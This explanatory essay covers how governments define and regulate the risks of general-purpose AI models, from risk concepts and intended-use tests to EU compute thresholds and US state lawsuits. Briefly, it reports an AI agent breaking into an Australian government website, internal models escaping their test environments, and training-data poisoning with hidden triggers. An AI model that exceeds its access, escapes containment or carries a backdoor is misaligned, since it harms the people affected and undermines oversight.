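# Why governments struggle to define the risks of general-purpose AI models, and how they can weigh them against the benefits

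## What risk means, and what is different about a general-purpose model

A general-purpose AI model is a computer program that can do many unrelated kinds of work, such as writing software, answering medical questions or summarising contracts. Since about 2023, governments have been trying to determine what dangers these models pose, how large those dangers are, and how much benefit would be lost by reducing them. In 2023 the British government hosted an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, which led to a recurring survey of the evidence. The latest edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), drew on advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. When it was published in February 2026, almost a billion people were using general-purpose AI.

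Governments regulate dangerous products, including medicines and aircraft, with methods that took decades to develop. These methods depend on facts about the product, such as what it is for and how it has behaved before. Many of these facts do not exist yet for a general-purpose model, and some probably never will.

### Models and the products built on them

The best-known general-purpose models are large language models (LLMs). To make one, a developer collects an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the internet, and trains a program to predict what comes next. The program contains billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called weights. When a prediction is wrong, training adjusts the weights slightly to improve later predictions. This stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A second stage, post-training, turns the text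 predictor into something people want to use. Human raters score its answers, or software checks its arithmetic, and training reinforces the answers that score well.

The developer of an LLM specifies a training procedure, not the model's abilities, and then tests the model to find out what it can do. An engineer designing a brake, by contrast, starts from a specification of what the brake must do. The goals of predicting text and giving accurate help also overlap only in part, which Bengio and colleagues give as one reason developers cannot reliably foresee how a new model will behave.

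A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of tasks, whereas narrow AI does one job, such as playing chess or sorting photographs of animals by species. Under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, a model is general-purpose if it is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks" and other companies can build it into a variety of products. How the developer markets the model makes no difference. LLMs are the main examples, but Bengio and colleagues also count image generators and programs that predict the structure of biological molecules.

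A model is also distinct from the product people use. ChatGPT, for example, is a product, or in technical terms a system, that combines several models, including GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and other software. Another company can use GPT-5 in a customer-service bot. The European Union's *Recital 97*, an explanatory note to the AI Act, also separates general-purpose models from AI systems, for the sake of legal certainty.

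The line between model and product matters because some safeguards, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with a weapon, are part of the product. Anyone who obtains the model itself can get that help without the filter. This is normally the case with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The line also matters because when hundreds of products share one model, a fault in the model appears in all of them.

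### Risk, hazard and uncertainty

*Article 3* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's online edition, defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Bengio and colleagues use almost the same words, as do older product safety standards. ISO 31000, the general standard for managing risk in organisations, defines risk more loosely as any effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, including good effects. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a review of where standard risk methods fail for the most capable models, prefer the narrower safety definition because the concern is harm to people.

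The EU's definition of risk combines the probability and severity of harm, but it does not require multiplying them. Suppose one danger has a 1 in 100 chance each year of killing one person, and another has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of killing a thousand. Multiplying probability by severity gives 0.01 expected deaths a year for both, but many people would pay more to prevent the second. The definition leaves open whether the two risks are equal.

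A hazard is anything that could cause harm, however unlikely the harm is. A tank of chlorine is the same hazard in a guarded plant as next to a school, but the risk is much greater next to the school. An LLM's ability to find security flaws in software is also a hazard. The risk depends on who can use it, what would stop them, and how quickly the software's owners fix the flaws. People arguing about AI often confuse hazard with risk. For example, a laboratory test shows that a model can do something dangerous, and a newspaper reports the test as a measurement of risk.

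Then there is the question of whether anyone can put a number on the chance. The economist Frank Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, kept the word "risk" for cases where one can, and used "uncertainty" for cases where one cannot. An insurer does not know whether a particular house will burn down, but it has records of thousands of similar houses and knows roughly how many burn each year. Knight's uncertainty arises when no such group of similar cases exists, because the situation is close to unique. Economists now call this Knightian uncertainty. (Knight's "risk" is narrower than the regulators' word, which covers harms with unknown odds too. The broader sense is the usual one in AI policy.)

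The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, restates the idea for regulators. Under risk, an official can list the possible outcomes and attach a probability to each, such as a 1 in 100,000 chance of death. Under Knightian uncertainty, the official can list the outcomes but cannot attach probabilities to them. Bounded cases fall between the two. In these, the official knows that a probability is, say, between 10% and 20%, but nobody can narrow it further. Under ignorance, the worst case, officials do not know what kinds of harm to list.

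Many economists deny that Knightian uncertainty is real. They argue that anyone can put a number on how likely something is, so there is always a probability to work with. Sunstein answers with an example from the philosopher Jon Elster. A political scientist could give you the probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would act on it. Knight himself accepted that people turn hunches into odds, and that for someone facing a single isolated decision it makes no practical difference whether the odds are measurable. A regulator, however, must defend its number to the companies it binds and the people it protects. Sunstein also observes that ignorance can turn into uncertainty, and uncertainty into risk, as information comes in.

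### How a regulator handles a drug

Suppose a company applies to sell a new pill to adults, at a given dose, for arthritis only. Many drugs can damage the liver, so the regulator knows to check for this, and doctors can confirm it with a laboratory test or a scan. In the trials, researchers count the injuries among patients who take the pill and among those who do not. Say, with invented figures, that 3 patients in 1,000 suffer liver damage with the pill and 1 in 1,000 without it. The pill then adds 2 cases per 1,000, so if doctors prescribe it to 200,000 people, the regulator should expect about 400 extra cases. The regulator weighs those cases against the relief the pill brings, checks how earlier arthritis drugs turned out, and then approves the pill, refuses it, or approves it with a warning.

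Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) use liver damage as an example in *Dark Speculation*. When a company applies for approval of a drug, doctors already know what liver damage is and what its consequences are, so the only open question is how often the drug causes it at a given dose. They add that it took medicine more than a century to build the shared vocabulary, diagnostic tools and reporting systems that make such harms countable.

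The same paper borrows a simple model from insurance that shows what has to be in place:

$$X(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{N(t)} Z_i$$

Here $N(t)$ is the number of harmful events up to time $t$, $Z_i$ is the loss from the $i$-th event, and $X(t)$ is the total loss. If the size of the losses does not depend on how many there are, the expected total is the average number of events times the average loss, which again combines chance with severity. For the pill, trials give an estimate of the average number of events, and hospital records give an estimate of the average loss. Estimating either one requires a description of the event, and for the most capable AI models, assessments often stop at that step.

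Drug regulation has its own failures, though. Carpenter and colleagues note that researchers can measure and model how harm from opioid painkillers spreads through a population, but the opioid epidemic still happened.

### What is missing for an LLM

An LLM has no stated use to test against. Safety standards start from a product's purpose, users and boundaries, and Ziosi and colleagues find that none of these is stable for frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). The usual remedy is to ask developers to list foreseeable uses and misuses, as Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) do in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*. This is sensible, but there is no clear point at which the list is complete, and according to Ziosi and colleagues most organisations do not draw one up systematically.

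A general-purpose model also has no fixed population of people exposed to its risks. Doctors prescribe an arthritis pill to people with arthritis, whereas the users of an LLM include surgeons, schoolchildren and fraudsters. Some use it inside another company's product without knowing which model it is. An LLM can also harm people who never used it or agreed to its terms of service, such as someone who loses their savings to a scam written with it.

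The best AI systems also improve markedly from month to month, whereas a pill approved today will have the same chemistry in ten years. Bengio and colleagues reported that coding agents could reliably finish some tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before, and models released since then can handle much longer ones. Skill in one area is a poor guide to skill in another. In the same survey, systems that pass licensing exams in law and medicine could still miscount the objects in a picture.

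Tools give a model new abilities without changing the model itself. When developers connect a model to a web browser, a memory and the controls of a computer, the result is an agent, a system that pursues a goal through many steps with little supervision. Testing the model without these tools can miss what the agent will do. In September 2026 it emerged that an OpenAI model had hacked an Australian government website. Mayger (2026) reports in *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* that the information it reached was not sensitive personal data. A model without an internet connection could not have reached that information.

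Finally, the record of past harm is short and patchy. Investigators have documented many cases of AI-assisted fraud and blackmail, but Bengio and colleagues found little systematic data on how common or severe they are. For rarer and larger harms, such as help with a biological weapon, the evidence comes from laboratory studies and modelling. Carpenter and colleagues sort harmful events into those that have happened, those that have only been imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. Most drug side effects fall in the first group, but many of the harms people worry about from frontier models do not. For the events nobody has imagined, officials are in what Sunstein calls ignorance.

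A short record is weak evidence that a catastrophe is either likely or unlikely. John Maynard Keynes, whom Sunstein quotes, mocked the habit of assuming that the future will resemble the present because we know nothing about how it will change. People make the same assumption when they dismiss a catastrophe because no technology has caused one of that kind before.

### Three groups of risk

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI by where the harm comes from.

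- Malicious use, where a person sets out to do harm with the system. They cover fraud and other criminal content, manipulation of opinion, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons.
- Malfunctions, where the system fails to do what its developer or user intended. These run from invented facts and faulty code to loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it.
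- Systemic risks, which come from very many people and firms using the technology at once. The survey covers effects on jobs and on people's ability to think and choose for themselves.

The EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, to mean large-scale harm specific to the most capable models, so readers of both documents can easily confuse the two meanings. The 2026 survey is also narrower than the first edition, which covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage.

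The groups are useful mainly because each calls for different evidence. To judge misuse, an official needs to know about attackers and what already holds them back. Judging malfunctions requires failure rates, while systemic effects show up only in statistics about whole populations, often years late. Some cases fit more than one group. The Australian break-in looks like a cyberattack, but the intruder was an AI agent, and the government's review addressed the reporting of "misaligned behaviour", which belongs with malfunctions.

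### The work a government has to do

Risk-management standards describe five stages for an organisation looking after its own product: plan, identify the risks, analyse them, evaluate whether they are acceptable, and reduce the ones that are not. A government's job is wider, since it answers for harms and benefits that fall on everyone. In rough order, it has to:

1. decide whether its rules attach to the model, to the products built on it, or to particular uses;
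2. decide which models the rules cover, for instance by the amount of computing that went into training them;
3. name the harms that count;
4. test what a model can do;
5. estimate how much harm that ability adds to what people could already do without it;
6. estimate the benefits;
7. compare the two, often without usable probabilities;
8. set a level of risk it will tolerate;
9. choose when to act, knowing that early rules may be bad ones and that waiting may leave people exposed.

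Mistakes in the early steps of a risk assessment affect the later ones. An official who has not identified a harm will not test for it, and a test result means little until someone has worked out what an attacker could do with a search engine alone.

Several obstacles affect all nine tasks. The science is immature, so researchers often cannot explain why a model produced a given output, and good test scores do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use. Developers know far more than officials about the training data and the problems that came up during development, and they keep much of this private. Competition rewards the company that releases first, while other people bear part of the harm when a model fails. Laws take years to pass. A drug regulator faces milder versions of these problems, but it can keep a drug off the market until it has seen the trial data, and few governments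 have a comparable power over AI models.

Some governments have begun to legislate. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, evaluate their models, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. In the United States, California's law on frontier developers took effect in January 2026, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027. The federal government has a nominally voluntary framework that grew out of a June 2026 executive order. The United Kingdom has no frontier AI statute.

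On 10 November 2026, Australian ministers said they would require frontier AI companies to maintain security controls, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents quickly, publish safety frameworks and keep up with changing standards. A new regulator would enforce these duties. The ministers described frontier AI as "the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge of current technological capability". The law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the announcement came with no draft bill, no start date and no threshold for deciding which companies or models the rules would cover.

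## Regulating a tool that has no fixed purpose

Product safety law classifies products by their intended purpose. A thermometer sold for taking a child's temperature is a medical device, while one sold for making jam is a kitchen tool that no health agency checks.

In one evening, one user might ask a general chatbot whether chest pain can wait until morning, and another whether a landlord may keep a deposit. A 15-year-old might write that nobody would miss them, and a freelance programmer might ask it to code the login page for a dental clinic's website. The same model answers all four, but if people did these four jobs, different authorities would oversee each one.

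| Request | Usual overseer in the United States | Usual overseer in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Advice on chest pain | State medical boards for doctors; the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for devices | National authorities for doctors; "notified bodies", private organisations that certify medical devices |
| Advice on the deposit | State courts and bar authorities, which license lawyers | National bars, under rules that differ by country |
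| Comfort for the teenager | State boards for therapists; the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general for consumer protection | National health and consumer authorities |
| The login page | Nobody for the programmer; federal health officials for the clinic's patient data | Nobody for the programmer; data protection authorities for the clinic |

Almost all of these bodies have power over licensed people or products with a declared purpose, but a general chatbot has neither a licence nor a declared purpose.

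### The American test for a medical device

The chest pain question shows the problem best because the law here is detailed. In the United States, a product is a medical device if, among other things, its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The FDA has no authority over software outside that definition. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) lists several kinds of software that Congress has excluded from the definition, including programs that encourage a healthy lifestyle without reference to disease and some tools whose recommendations a doctor can check independently.

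So the outcome depends on the word "intended". The federal rule, reproduced in eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), refers to the "objective intent" of whoever is responsible for the label. The FDA can infer that intent from a company's claims, the product's design, or the way the company distributes it. It can also consider whether the company knows that people use the product for purposes not on the label, and a disclaimer doesn't settle the question. When the FDA last revised the rule, the law firm Sidley's *Five Ways FDA's New Final Rule on Intended Use Could Affect Consumer Products* (2021) pointed out that promotional claims were no longer central to the test.

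OpenAI came close to offering a medical device in January 2026 with ChatGPT Health, which explains test results and draws on medical records that users upload. The company said it "is not intended for diagnosis or treatment". In *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (Petrie-Flom Center, 2026), Quincy Martin and Alex Peile argue that the FDA could regulate it anyway. OpenAI knows that users ask about their symptoms, and Martin and Peile treat the lack of guardrails against this as a design choice, which the FDA's rule on intended use accepts as evidence of intent.

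Martin and Peile's argument could also apply to search engines. Their owners know that people look up symptoms, yet the FDA does not treat search engines as medical devices. Martin and Peile distinguish the two on the grounds that the chatbot fits its answer to the user's own records, so the answer looks like a judgement about that person. This distinction works for ChatGPT Health, but less well for an ordinary chatbot, which has only what the user has typed and will still answer the question about chest pain.

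A company that does declare a medical purpose is treated very differently. UpDoc, a clinical AI company, announced in June 2026 that the FDA had cleared its product, which UpDoc describes, according to McGuireWoods, as the first medical device software with language models that patients talk to directly. IntuitionLabs' *FDA Clears First LLM as a Medical Device* describes a prescription-only tool that logs blood glucose, meals and symptoms and carries out insulin instructions set by a physician. UpDoc went through federal review for this narrow use, while a general chatbot that disclaims every medical purpose can discuss insulin and chest pain without any review. The test therefore gives companies a reason to be vague about what their products are for.

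*Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2025) reports that two popular LLMs, given a range of clinical scenarios, readily produced the kind of decision support that the FDA regulates. According to the abstract of the preprint, *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices* (2024), they did so despite instructions to follow FDA guidelines. Those models are now old, but the result matters for regulation because a company cannot keep a general model within a legal category just by instructing it to stay there.

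To test the advice ChatGPT Health gives, Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai wrote 60 patient descriptions and varied the circumstances of each in 16 ways, producing 960 responses. Three physicians independently decided how urgent each case was. AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* reports that the chatbot handled cases of intermediate urgency well, but understated the urgency of 52% of true emergencies and overstated it in 65% of non-urgent cases. Because the patients were fictional, the study doesn't show what real people would have done without the chatbot. It does show that a widely available product was performing triage, a clinical task, before any regulator or independent researcher had evaluated its safety.

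In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, proposing to rank their functions by how far they direct or take action and by how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. The agency accepts that open-ended inputs make it harder to confine a product to its intended use, as Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports, and it asks whether adding "talk to your doctor" makes a chatbot's advice any less directive. But Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the paper leaves open whether a given function counts as a device. That is the main question for a general chatbot. The agency also wants manufacturers to evaluate the finished device rather than the underlying model, though model developers could volunteer information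 about the model. Formal guidance may be months or years away.

### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest product duties on "high-risk" AI systems. A system can count as high-risk if it is, or is a safety part of, a product that already needs outside certification, such as many medical devices. It can also count if its provider intends it for a use on a list that includes hiring, credit scoring, education and critical infrastructure. Both routes depend on intended purpose, which the Act defines as the use the provider intends, as set out in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. That definition relies more on the company's own words than the American one does.

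European medical device law works similarly. *New regulatory thinking is needed for AI-based personalised drug and cell therapies* explains that a tool needs approval if it is sold with a specific claim to give advice on diagnosis or therapy, and that chatbots marketed as advising patients are probably on the EU market illegally. There is a good argument that a chatbot sold without such a claim is not a medical device and, for that reason, not high-risk.

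The Act also covers cases where someone later changes a system's purpose. For example, if a recruitment agency uses an ordinary chatbot to rank job applicants, the chatbot becomes a high-risk system and the Act treats the agency as its provider. The agency must then carry out the provider's duties, including risk management, testing and technical documentation, for a model whose training data and weights it has never seen. The developer owes its commercial customers some documentation, but not access to the model's internals.

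The other requests expose different gaps. A court can punish a lawyer who files a brief citing a case that the chatbot invented, but if a tenant relies on the same case against a landlord, there is no licence to take away. American states forbid practising law without a licence, but they wrote those rules for people, and it is unsettled how they apply to software. The EU's high-risk list covers systems that help judges research and apply the law, but not a chatbot that advises a tenant.

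If the login page leaks patient records, American and European officials would pursue the clinic, which might then sue the programmer. But neither the clinic nor the programmer can correct the model or find out why it wrote insecure code, and it may be making the same mistake for other clinics.

### The distressed teenager and the state lawsuits

A chatbot that never claims to be a therapist does not need the licence that a human therapist does. *If a therapy bot walks like a duck* (Ostermann, Freyer and colleagues, 2025) points to documented harms, including suicides, and argues that medical device law should cover LLMs that behave like therapists. The EU's AI Act bans systems that exploit a child's age to distort their behaviour in seriously harmful ways, and requires companies to make clear to users that they are talking to a machine. Neither rule obviously covers a chatbot that handles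 a crisis badly.

In the United States, state attorneys general have turned to consumer protection law, which doesn't require a product to have one purpose. In December 2025, 42 of them wrote to the main AI companies demanding safeguards. ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses* reports that their letter referred to at least six deaths in which chatbots had allegedly played a part. Kentucky then sued Character Technologies over its companion chatbot. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) describes the suit as the first state action against an AI chatbot. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026.

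The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) describes advertisements in which ChatGPT helps run a 2,000-acre farm, fix cars and sell tamales, and social media posts that present it as an option for managing healthcare. Florida alleges that OpenAI promoted ChatGPT as "capable of doing nearly anything" without disclosing in those advertisements that it makes mistakes. Under this theory, the same breadth that keeps ChatGPT out of any single regulator's category is part of the case against OpenAI. Florida also argues that ChatGPT is a public nuisance, a long-standing legal term for conduct that endangers a whole community.

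On 14 October 2026 Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. They allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, feeds paranoia and coaches people towards suicide or violence. KSAT's *States sue AI giant OpenAI* (2026) reports that Arizona also alleges ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents. OpenAI replied that it has already built protections for children, and that ChatGPT is for people aged 13 and over, with a parent's permission required for those under 18. It also said that nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information, skills or productivity.

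No court has established any of the allegations. They may also be partly out of date. Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI* notes that they might all concern events before August, when OpenAI introduced a version for teenagers. But the watchdog group Common Sense Media has since found that some of that version's protections do not work as intended.

Even if the states win, lawsuits are a limited tool. They begin after somebody has been hurt, and eight courts may reach different conclusions about the same chatbot. But they can force changes that no regulator has ordered. In August 2026 Meta agreed to stronger child-safety measures in an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state. The suits can also go far beyond consumer protection. According to TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns*, Arkansas wants restrictions on advanced AI testing and self-improving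 models until OpenAI adds safeguards. A state judge would then be using a statute meant for misleading sales to decide how a company may conduct frontier research.

### The case for regulating uses

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) makes the best argument for continuing to regulate by use despite these gaps. Harm depends on context. The concern is unsuitable material when a model writes children's stories, invented facts and breaches of client confidentiality when it drafts legal documents, and discrimination when it screens job applicants. The paper calls rules for the model itself "broad in scope, but shallow in substance" because they have to leave out these details and rely on technical properties such as the model's size, which are easy to measure but give an official little information about any particular harm.

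They also point out that officials can start with existing employment, credit and housing rules, which regulators were applying to automated decisions for years before ChatGPT. An employer who discriminates breaks the law whichever software was involved. If a duty attaches to the model, its cost falls on every use, so someone who wants help with a recipe also pays for protection against dangerous applications.

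Regulating AI by its use can also be expensive. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, examines HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and business users to write risk plans and impact assessments for any AI system making decisions that materially affect access to jobs, insurance, housing or similar services. The bill defined "decision" so loosely that an employer advertising a vacancy on social media might have had to assess the algorithm that chose who saw the advertisement. Better drafting could fix much of this, since a narrower definition would have spared the employer and still covered software that rejects applicants.

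A legislature that regulates uses has to name them, and even careful drafting cannot anticipate them all, because people keep finding new uses for general-purpose models. Few legislators in 2021 would have listed late-night conversations with lonely teenagers. Regulation by use also does not address dangers that arise while a developer is still training or testing a model, before it is put to use.

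### The case for regulating models

Products built on the same model share its faults, and the firms selling them may not know it. For example, someone might plant malicious text in the training data so that the model misbehaves when it encounters a particular trigger. Only the developer can search the training data or retrain the model, so it makes sense to give the developer the duty to deal with such faults. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who don't favour regulating by model, accept that the people deploying a model can seldom detect properties that training put into it. A rule telling users to be careful does little to help them if the model deceives or blackmails them.

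Some harm also happens before there is a product. In 2026, models that developers were running internally, with no customer or intended use, escaped from their test environments. The Cato Institute cites these incidents as evidence that existing government institutions are poorly equipped for these risks. Mondaq (2026) compares a high-risk system to a supersonic aircraft and a powerful general-purpose model to a jet engine, which could go into many aircraft, civilian or military. An engine can also explode during testing, before anyone installs it in an aircraft.

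Regulating individual models can also miss some risks. A carefully tested model can still do harm when a landlord uses it to screen tenants unfairly. Khutsishvili (2025), in *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act*, objects that the Act treats large-scale risk as a technical property of the model and neglects the surrounding institutions, which largely determine whether the harm happens. Ball and Ramakrishnan add cases in which the danger doesn't come from any single model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, run together hundreds of small models that are each too limited to attract attention, or pair a capable agent that lacks knowledge of biological weapons with a weaker model that has it.

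### How the EU came to regulate both

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, had no rules for general-purpose models. It sorted AI by use, banning a few applications and placing duties on the high-risk ones. Under that draft, a small company building a hiring tool on somebody else's model would have carried all the duties, so national governments were soon debating how to treat systems without a single purpose. About a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, the governments adopted a negotiating position that would have extended some of the high-risk duties to general-purpose systems.

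The European Parliament went further in June 2023 and proposed placing duties directly on the developers of large models. That November, France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules on the models themselves and suggested codes of conduct instead, partly out of concern for Europe's young AI companies. In December 2023, negotiators reached a compromise that kept the original rules on uses and added rules for models. Developers of general-purpose models would have to document them and respect copyright, with lighter requirements for many open models. Developers of the most powerful models would also have to assess and reduce systemic risks.

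In *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) describe the result as a chain of three parties: the company that makes the model, the company that builds a system with it, and the organisation that uses the system. (Amazon and Microsoft were among the project's supporters.) They find gaps in the reporting duties along this chain. A developer whose model falls below the systemic-risk line has no duty to report serious incidents, and the Act does not require that developer and the companies building on its model to tell each other about them. If a booking assistant built on such a model starts giving dangerous medical advice on a clinic's website, its maker need not warn the model's developer, and the developer need not warn anybody else who uses the model. AI agents, which move between tasks on their own, fit neither the high-risk category nor the model category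 well.

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". A developer whose unreleased model does damage during testing can argue that the Act's rules for these models did not yet apply. Part of the case for regulating models is that they can do harm before release, and the EU's rules may miss some of that harm. The Commission has had the power to fine developers for breaking the model rules since 2 August 2026, so the developer's argument may soon matter.

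### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose applying the rules to the developer as a company. Their sample text would cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on research into broadly capable AI. They draw the idea from finance, where regulators supervise the bank itself because its failure can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight. Regulators can judge drugs product by product because a drug does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. An AI company resembles the bank, because its models' safety depends continuously on how it guards its secrets, vets its staff, monitors its systems and responds to attacks.

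Supervising companies also avoids the need to define a "new" model. A rule that requires disclosure for each new model needs such a definition, which is hard to write when developers constantly adjust, combine and extend existing models. A supervised company could instead report regularly on any dangerous abilities it has found in anything it is training, storing or offering to the public. It would also have to report major decisions between those reports, whatever it called them.

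A company could split its spending among subsidiaries to stay under the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this would be easy to spot, because so few firms are at the frontier and banking law already accounts for such arrangements. They are more worried about dangerous abilities spreading to cheaper models from smaller developers. If a model well behind the frontier could help someone make a biological weapon, supervising the largest companies would not be enough. They admit they "do not have any very good answer" to this. They suggest investing heavily in making critical infrastructure harder to attack, since strict controls on who may possess a model would threaten personal liberty and might not work.

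The idea has drawn interest in Washington. Lawfare reports that the executive branch is considering a self-regulatory organisation for AI, an industry body whose rules would legally bind every frontier developer. A government supervisor would oversee it, and appeals would go to the federal courts. California's law already mixes model-based and company-based regulation. It uses the computing power that went into a model to decide which developers it covers, then places duties on the company, including protection for employees who raise concerns. Ball and Ramakrishnan think such a mixture could be a sensible intermediate step.

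Supervising the developer still does nothing about a recruitment agency that ranks applicants unfairly, or a landlord who uses a sound model to screen tenants unfairly. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this and would keep some rules on particular uses. It is less clear which rules would protect the tenant who was given an invented court case. The developer may have met every safety duty in a frontier law, and no professional gave the advice, so the tenant is left with consumer law and possible action by a state attorney general.

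## Deciding which models the rules cover

To supervise models, or the companies that make them, a government needs a rule for choosing which ones. Ideally it would pick the models that could do serious harm, but it cannot observe that directly, and developers want to know whether the rules apply before they spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training. So legislators choose among stand-ins that are easier to check: the amount of computation used in training, scores on tests of ability, the developer's revenue and the number of users. Most laws on frontier models start with computation.

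### Counting the computation

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, mostly additions and multiplications, that chips carry out to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The totals are very large, so legal thresholds are written as powers of ten. For example, 10²⁵ is a 1 followed by 25 zeros.

For many LLMs a simple formula gives a good estimate:

$$C \approx 6 \times P \times D$$

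Here *C* is the training compute, *P* is the number of parameters (also called weights) and *D* is the number of training tokens, the words and word fragments that the model processes. For each token, the forward pass through the network produces a prediction and takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass works out how to adjust each parameter and takes about four more, which brings the total to about six.

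Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

$$6 \times (4.05 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.56 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.8 \times 10^{25}$$

That is nearly four times the EU's line of 10²⁵ for its strictest model rules, and a little over a third of California's line of 10²⁶. Meta therefore owes the EU risk assessments for this model, while California does not count it as a frontier model at all. (Because Meta released it before August 2025, the EU gives the company until August 2027 to comply.)

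A developer can also estimate training compute from its hardware records, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that peak they achieved. Meta reported 30.84 million chip-hours for the same model, on Nvidia chips with a peak of about 989 trillion operations a second. If the chips averaged half their peak, the total is 5.5 × 10²⁵ operations. The two methods agree only if the chips averaged about 35% of their peak. For Llama, both estimates fall between the European and Californian thresholds, so the gap doesn't affect which rules apply, but it could for a model close to either threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) let developers choose their method and call for an estimate accurate to within 30%.

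Compute has several advantages as a legal test. Developers have to reserve chips before training begins, so they can estimate beforehand whether a model will cross the threshold. A single number reflects both the model's size and the amount of training data. Compute also tracks ability reasonably well. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that follows trends in AI, calls it a useful proxy because models trained with more compute tend to score higher on benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions. Very few universities or small firms can afford 10²⁵ operations, so the test excludes nearly all of them without a written exemption.

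### The European rule

The EU sets two thresholds. The lower one helps decide whether a model is general-purpose, because the AI Act's phrase "a wide range of distinct tasks" contains no number. Under the July 2025 guidelines, a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The Commission's consultation draft had set the figure at 10²², according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). Several of the models used to set the draft figure turned out to be academic research projects, which the Commission decided were a poor guide to commercial models.

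The 10²³ FLOP threshold has exceptions in both directions. A program that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even at 10²⁴ FLOP, and a surprisingly versatile model below 10²³ is. The Commission chose 10²³ as the typical training compute for a model with a billion parameters, the size that a recital of the Act treats as a sign of generality. But the Commission's own examples show that parameter count and training compute are only loosely related. One language model with 3.8 billion parameters falls below the threshold, at 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, while another with only 600 million exceeds it, at 1.3 × 10²³, because its developer trained it on far more text.

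Article 51 sets the upper threshold, for models with what the Act calls "systemic risk". A model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", defined as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has such capabilities, but compute is not itself the legal test.

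The European Commission expects a developer to estimate a model's total training compute before the main training run starts. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the figure and the method. Otherwise, the developer must keep tracking the total, because later training adds to it.

A developer can contest the presumption when it notifies the Commission, but it carries the burden of proof. It might use actual or forecast benchmark results to show that its model will be well behind the best. How far the model exceeds the threshold also matters, so a model at 1.1 × 10²⁵ should have an easier case than one at 10²⁶. The Commission does not accept a promise of strong safeguards as grounds for an exemption, because it considers that the model still poses the risk and that safeguards are how the developer meets its duties. Those duties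 apply while the Commission considers the case and end when it accepts the developer's argument, though it can reopen the question if the facts change.

The Commission can also designate a model below the line, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII of the Act lists what to consider, including the model's size, data, benchmark results, kinds of input and output, and number of users. Six months after a designation, the developer can ask for a review if it has new reasons. A developer that crosses 10²⁵ without notifying the Commission risks designation and a fine.

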